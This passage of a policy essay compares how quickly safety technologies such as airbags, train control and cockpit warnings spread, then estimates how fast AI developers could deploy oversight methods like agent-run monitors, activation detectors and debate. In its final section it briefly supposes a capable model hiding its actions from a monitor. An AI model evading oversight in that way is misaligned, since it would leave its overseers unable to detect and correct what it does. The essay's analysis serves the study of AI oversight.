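The table counts airbags as adopted when every new car had one, but many drivers got them much later. In 2010, thirteen years after that date, about one in eight registered vehicles still had no driver's airbag. The figure comes from *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyses insurance losses. The institute matched records of which models offered a feature with counts of the vehicles on the road. It then projected those counts forward, assuming people would keep buying and scrapping cars at about the usual rates.

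Researchers at an insurers' institute summed up the early results in a rule of thumb: a feature takes at least 30 years from its first sale to reach 95% of registered vehicles. The institute has repeated the study many times, and the 2024 edition of *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* gives longer periods for newer features. The first two rows of the table use the 2012 forecasts, and the others use the 2024 forecasts.

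| Feature | First sold | New models offering it | Registered vehicles with it | Reaches 95% of registered vehicles | Years from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's airbag | 1984 | Nearly all (2010) | 88% (2010) | 2016 | 32 |
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | 100% (2010) | 88% (2010) | 2015 | 30 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 95% (2010) | 27% (2010) | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 99% (2023) | 57% (2023) | 2040 | 38 |
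| Automatic emergency braking (front) | 2006 | 88% (2023) | 28% (2023) | 2045 | 39 |

Features spread much faster among new models than among cars on the road. Within 15 years of its first sale, stability control was available in 95% of new models, but barely a quarter of registered vehicles had it as standard or optional equipment. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the institute counts each model once regardless of how many people buy it, and new features tend to appear first on luxury cars that sell in small numbers.

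Most of the gap is simple arithmetic. If every new car had a feature from a certain date, the time needed to spread it to all cars would be roughly:

years to replace the stock = vehicles in use ÷ new vehicles sold each year

*New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* divides 240 million registered vehicles by annual sales of 10 million and estimates that replacing the fleet takes 24 years. Full replacement takes longer, because owners scrap some newer cars after crashes and keep some old ones for decades. Automotive Fleet reports that side airbags took ten years to become available in a quarter of registered vehicles and five more to reach half, but the insurers' researchers expected them to take another 16 years to reach 95%.

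A mandate can only partly shorten this process. In 2012 the institute estimated that forward collision warning, which alerts a driver about to hit the vehicle in front, would reach 95% of vehicles in 2049. If a rule had required it on every new car from 2013, the date would have been 2034, which is 15 years earlier but still 21 years after the rule began.

The forecast for stability control moved from 2029 in the 2012 study to 2034 in the 2024 one, although the feature has been required on new light vehicles since September 2011. This is partly because Americans are keeping cars longer. The National Safety Council puts the average age of a passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, up about 10% in a decade. The later study also covered 40 model years instead of 37, so it included more old cars. Front automatic braking spread faster than the institute's researchers forecast in 2019. They expected 24%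 of vehicles to have it in 2023, and the estimate for that year was 28%.

Railroads and airlines could add couplers or warning systems to equipment they already owned instead of waiting for it to wear out. Retrofitting usually costs more than installing a device in the factory. For the simplest collision-avoidance model, GAO reported an estimated installation cost of $2,400 in an existing aircraft and $360 during construction. Car owners would face a similar extra cost for each feature they added, and the law does not require them to retrofit.

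### What quick responses had in common

The two aviation warning systems offer the clearest comparison, because the same regulator required both and largely the same airlines had to fit them. Airlines took one year to fit ground proximity warnings and seven to fit collision avoidance. They could buy ground proximity warnings in 1974, but no company had a commercial collision avoidance system to sell when Congress required one. If the count starts from the first commercial units, the difference shrinks from six years to less than three, so the lack of a finished product explains about half of it.

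Train control was also unfinished, and the last stage of the work depended more on the number of connections between railroads than on the number of railroads. GAO counted only 42 railroads that had to adopt it, but each one that owned track had to make its system work with those of the railroads that ran trains over that track, and there were 227 such pairs. By March 2019 the railroads had finished 38 of them, or 17%, according to Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2019). Schanoes put the share at 65.5% in August 2020, when almost 99% of the required track already had working equipment.

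The number of adopters affects the speed of adoption less than one might expect. Thousands of hospitals bought oximeters within about five years, since each could buy one without consulting the others. Smoke alarms took 15 years to reach tens of millions of households, although they were cheap and needed no cooperation. Having few adopters probably helps most when a regulator or an industry body has to deal with each one. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to nearly all their new light vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. The share of new models with automatic braking as standard rose from 6% in 2015 to 78% in 2023.

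That promise carried no legal penalty, and makers of heavier vehicles were slower. *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported that Ford had fitted autobrake to 78% of its vehicles weighing between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, and General Motors to 6%. For light vehicles, IIHS also gave makers a commercial reason to move faster by publishing crash-test ratings that customers read. Its *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) found that the share of models with a good rating rose by about 2 percentage points a year under its oldest test, introduced in 1995, and by 6 under one introduced in 2012.

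In three of these cases, Congress set a deadline for fitting equipment to trains or aircraft already in service, and each time Congress or the regulator later extended it. The 1893 Act allowed 4.8 years for couplers, and the railroads took 7.4. The 1987 law allowed four years for collision avoidance, and airlines got six. The 2008 Act allowed 7.2 years for train control, and the railroads took 12.2. All three took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as Congress had first allowed. The law that made airbags compulsory in new cars kept its original deadlines, probably because carmakers could already make airbags and did not have to modify old cars.

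Rapid adoption can also do harm. American regulators required every new car of the 1974 model year to have an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. The interlock was already developed, there were few carmakers, and regulators kept to the deadline. Drivers hated it, and Congress cancelled the requirement in October 1974. Waters, Macnabb and Brown, in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, judge that the interlock probably created as much resentment of seat belts as support for them.

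Ground proximity warnings, the quickest case, had all these conditions in their favour. But ten or so cases can't show how much each condition contributes, because the slow ones usually lacked several at once. Cost could also explain the differences in speed. Train control cost the largest railroads more than $11 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*, while an oximeter cost a few thousand dollars.

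### Drivers in sequence

Most techniques spread under several drivers, one after another. The table lists the main ones in the order in which they appeared.

| Technique | Drivers, in order |
|---|---|
| Boiler inspection | Steamboat disaster (1865), insurance (1866), factory explosion (1905), state mandate (1907) |
| Automatic couplers | Industry champions and brake trials (1880s), conflicting state laws, federal mandate (1893) |
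| Ground proximity warning | An engineer as champion (1960s), crash and mandate (1974) |
| Smoke alarms | Falling cost (1970s), mandates for new homes and, in some places, existing ones |
| Pulse oximeters | Malpractice costs (1970s), practical monitor (1983), champions and professional standards (1986 to 1989) |
| Airbags | Mandate for passive restraints (1984), demand from buyers (about 1990), mandate for airbags (1991) |
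| Train control | Repeated crashes, then a crash and a mandate (2008) |
| Web encryption | Surveillance disclosures (2013), free certificates (2015), browser warnings (2017 to 2018) |
| Table saws | Lawsuits (from about 2006), proposed mandate (2017, withdrawn 2025) |

The most common sequence was an accident followed by a mandate, as with collision avoidance, train control, fire suppression and ground proximity warnings. The mandate came anywhere from less than a month to just under two years after the accident. In several other cases, firms and households with something to gain adopted in response to the early drivers, and a later rule covered the rest. Railroads had fitted automatic couplers to about 95% of passenger cars before Congress acted, and nearly half of American homes had smoke alarms before most local laws could have had much effect.

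Airbags had the most complicated sequence. In 1977 the transportation secretary ordered airbags or automatic belts in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order. Consumer groups and car insurers sued the government and won, so this lawsuit affected the regulator directly and carmakers only indirectly. The replacement rule of 1984 would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. Waters and colleagues describe how carmakers, which had complained about belts for years, suddenly became strong supporters of belt laws.

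The rule survived, but carmakers could meet it with automatic belts instead of airbags. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) credits customers with the spread of airbags, because they thought airbags were safer and by the early 1990s would choose a car for having one. So regulation created the market for automatic protection, and customers then chose airbags. Albaum was on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading supporter of airbags that also paid for the study, though he says it never tried to influence his views. Airbags were standard on about a quarter of new models by 1990, the year before Congress required them, which supports his account.

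None of the techniques that reached near-complete adoption clearly had only one driver, though antilock brakes came closest. The government never required them, and early research found no safety benefit, yet they spread through the car fleet faster than stability control, which saved lives and became compulsory. Buyers seem to have wanted them anyway. Like the oximeter, antilock brakes show that a technique can spread quickly because users want it.

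When a technique takes fifty years to spread, accidents, lawsuits and price cuts can all happen in that time, and historians tend to include all of them in the story, so some of the drivers in the table may have made little difference. The cases are better evidence that one driver was rarely enough than that drivers must occur in a particular order.

### Cases the comparison leaves out

Most of the techniques in these tables were eventually adopted, because people write histories of seat belts and couplers but seldom of devices that nobody bought. Techniques that have not been adopted also have no response time to record. Leaving them out makes delays look shorter and drivers look more effective than they are.

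By December 2026, the wait for flesh-sensing table saws had lasted 27 years, longer than seven of the ten completed waits, even though they met most of the conditions for a quick response. SawStop was a finished product, only a few large manufacturers needed to adopt it, and their saws did not have to work together. But no deadline ever took effect, and the patents hindered adoption. There was also no focusing event, because people hurt themselves on the blades one at a time and none of those injuries would lead the national news as a plane crash does.

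The comparison also leaves out techniques that spread almost at once, such as ether, and those that firms were right to reject. Most of the cases are American, and four of the twelve come from aviation or the railroads after 1950, where one national regulator could set binding rules for a whole industry. Adoption might follow a different pattern in countries with different courts and insurers.

The speed of adoption also depends on whether it is measured by installation or by use. American carmakers had to fit seat belts from 1968, within two years of the law that allowed the government to require them. Thirty years later only about 60% of Americans wore them, compared with 90% or more in Canada and Australia, where the law made people buckle up. Counting installations would overstate adoption in the same way for smoke alarms without batteries or monitors whose alerts nobody reads.

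### How fast AI developers could respond

Frontier AI developers meet several of the conditions for a quick response. There are only a few developers, and one company's monitor does not have to work with another's models. They also have no old products in customers' hands to replace, because they run their models on servers they control. The exception is models that people can download and run themselves. Developers cannot change those copies, which may stay in use for years, like old cars without airbags.

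OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of tools four months after the Hugging Face break-in, much faster than any case in the first table, but that is only one company's response. The industry's response time would run until the last major developer had done the same, and by early December 2026 there was no public date for that.

The number of months a response takes also matters less than how many models a developer builds in that time. An airliner stays in service for about 25 years, so the one-year response on ground proximity warnings took 4% of an aircraft's life. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a one-year response spans four models, and a seven-year response like the one for collision avoidance would span 28. In the four months OpenAI took to respond, it released GPT-6 Astra and shelved its planned successor.

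Frequent new models also make it harder to say when adoption is complete. A developer can install a monitor very quickly, but has to test it again on each new model.

How quickly developers could respond to a driver depends mostly on which methods are finished. The ratings in the last column are estimates based on who already uses each method and what tests have shown.

| Method | State in December 2026 | Could a developer deploy it at once? |
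|---|---|---|
| A person on call with the power to stop any agent's run | Needs staff and clear authority, no new research | Yes |
| An AI monitor that reads every agent run that uses tools | OpenAI reports full internal coverage | Yes, within weeks or months |
| An AI critic that lists faults in computer code | In daily use at OpenAI and by its customers | Yes |
| Cheap detectors that read a model's internal activity | In use at Anthropic against weapons questions, and at OpenAI for monitoring agents | Yes, after the developer fits them to each model |
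| Regenerating a suspicious step and comparing the versions | Researchers have tested it on system administration tasks | Probably after some months of engineering |
| Debate between AI systems before a judge | Still a research method | No |

The methods rated "yes" resemble ground proximity warnings in 1974. If a driver appeared in 2027, they could spread through the industry within a year, provided somebody checked. None of them guarantees that a monitor will catch a capable model that tries to hide what it is doing, so quick adoption would still leave the hardest part of scalable oversight unsolved.

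Debate is closer to collision avoidance in 1956, when engineers knew roughly what they wanted but had nothing to install. If a law required debate within two years, developers would probably miss the deadline. If they overran as companies did under the three American transport laws, they would finish in three years or slightly more. But engineers knew how to test the equipment those laws required, and nobody yet has such a test for debate.
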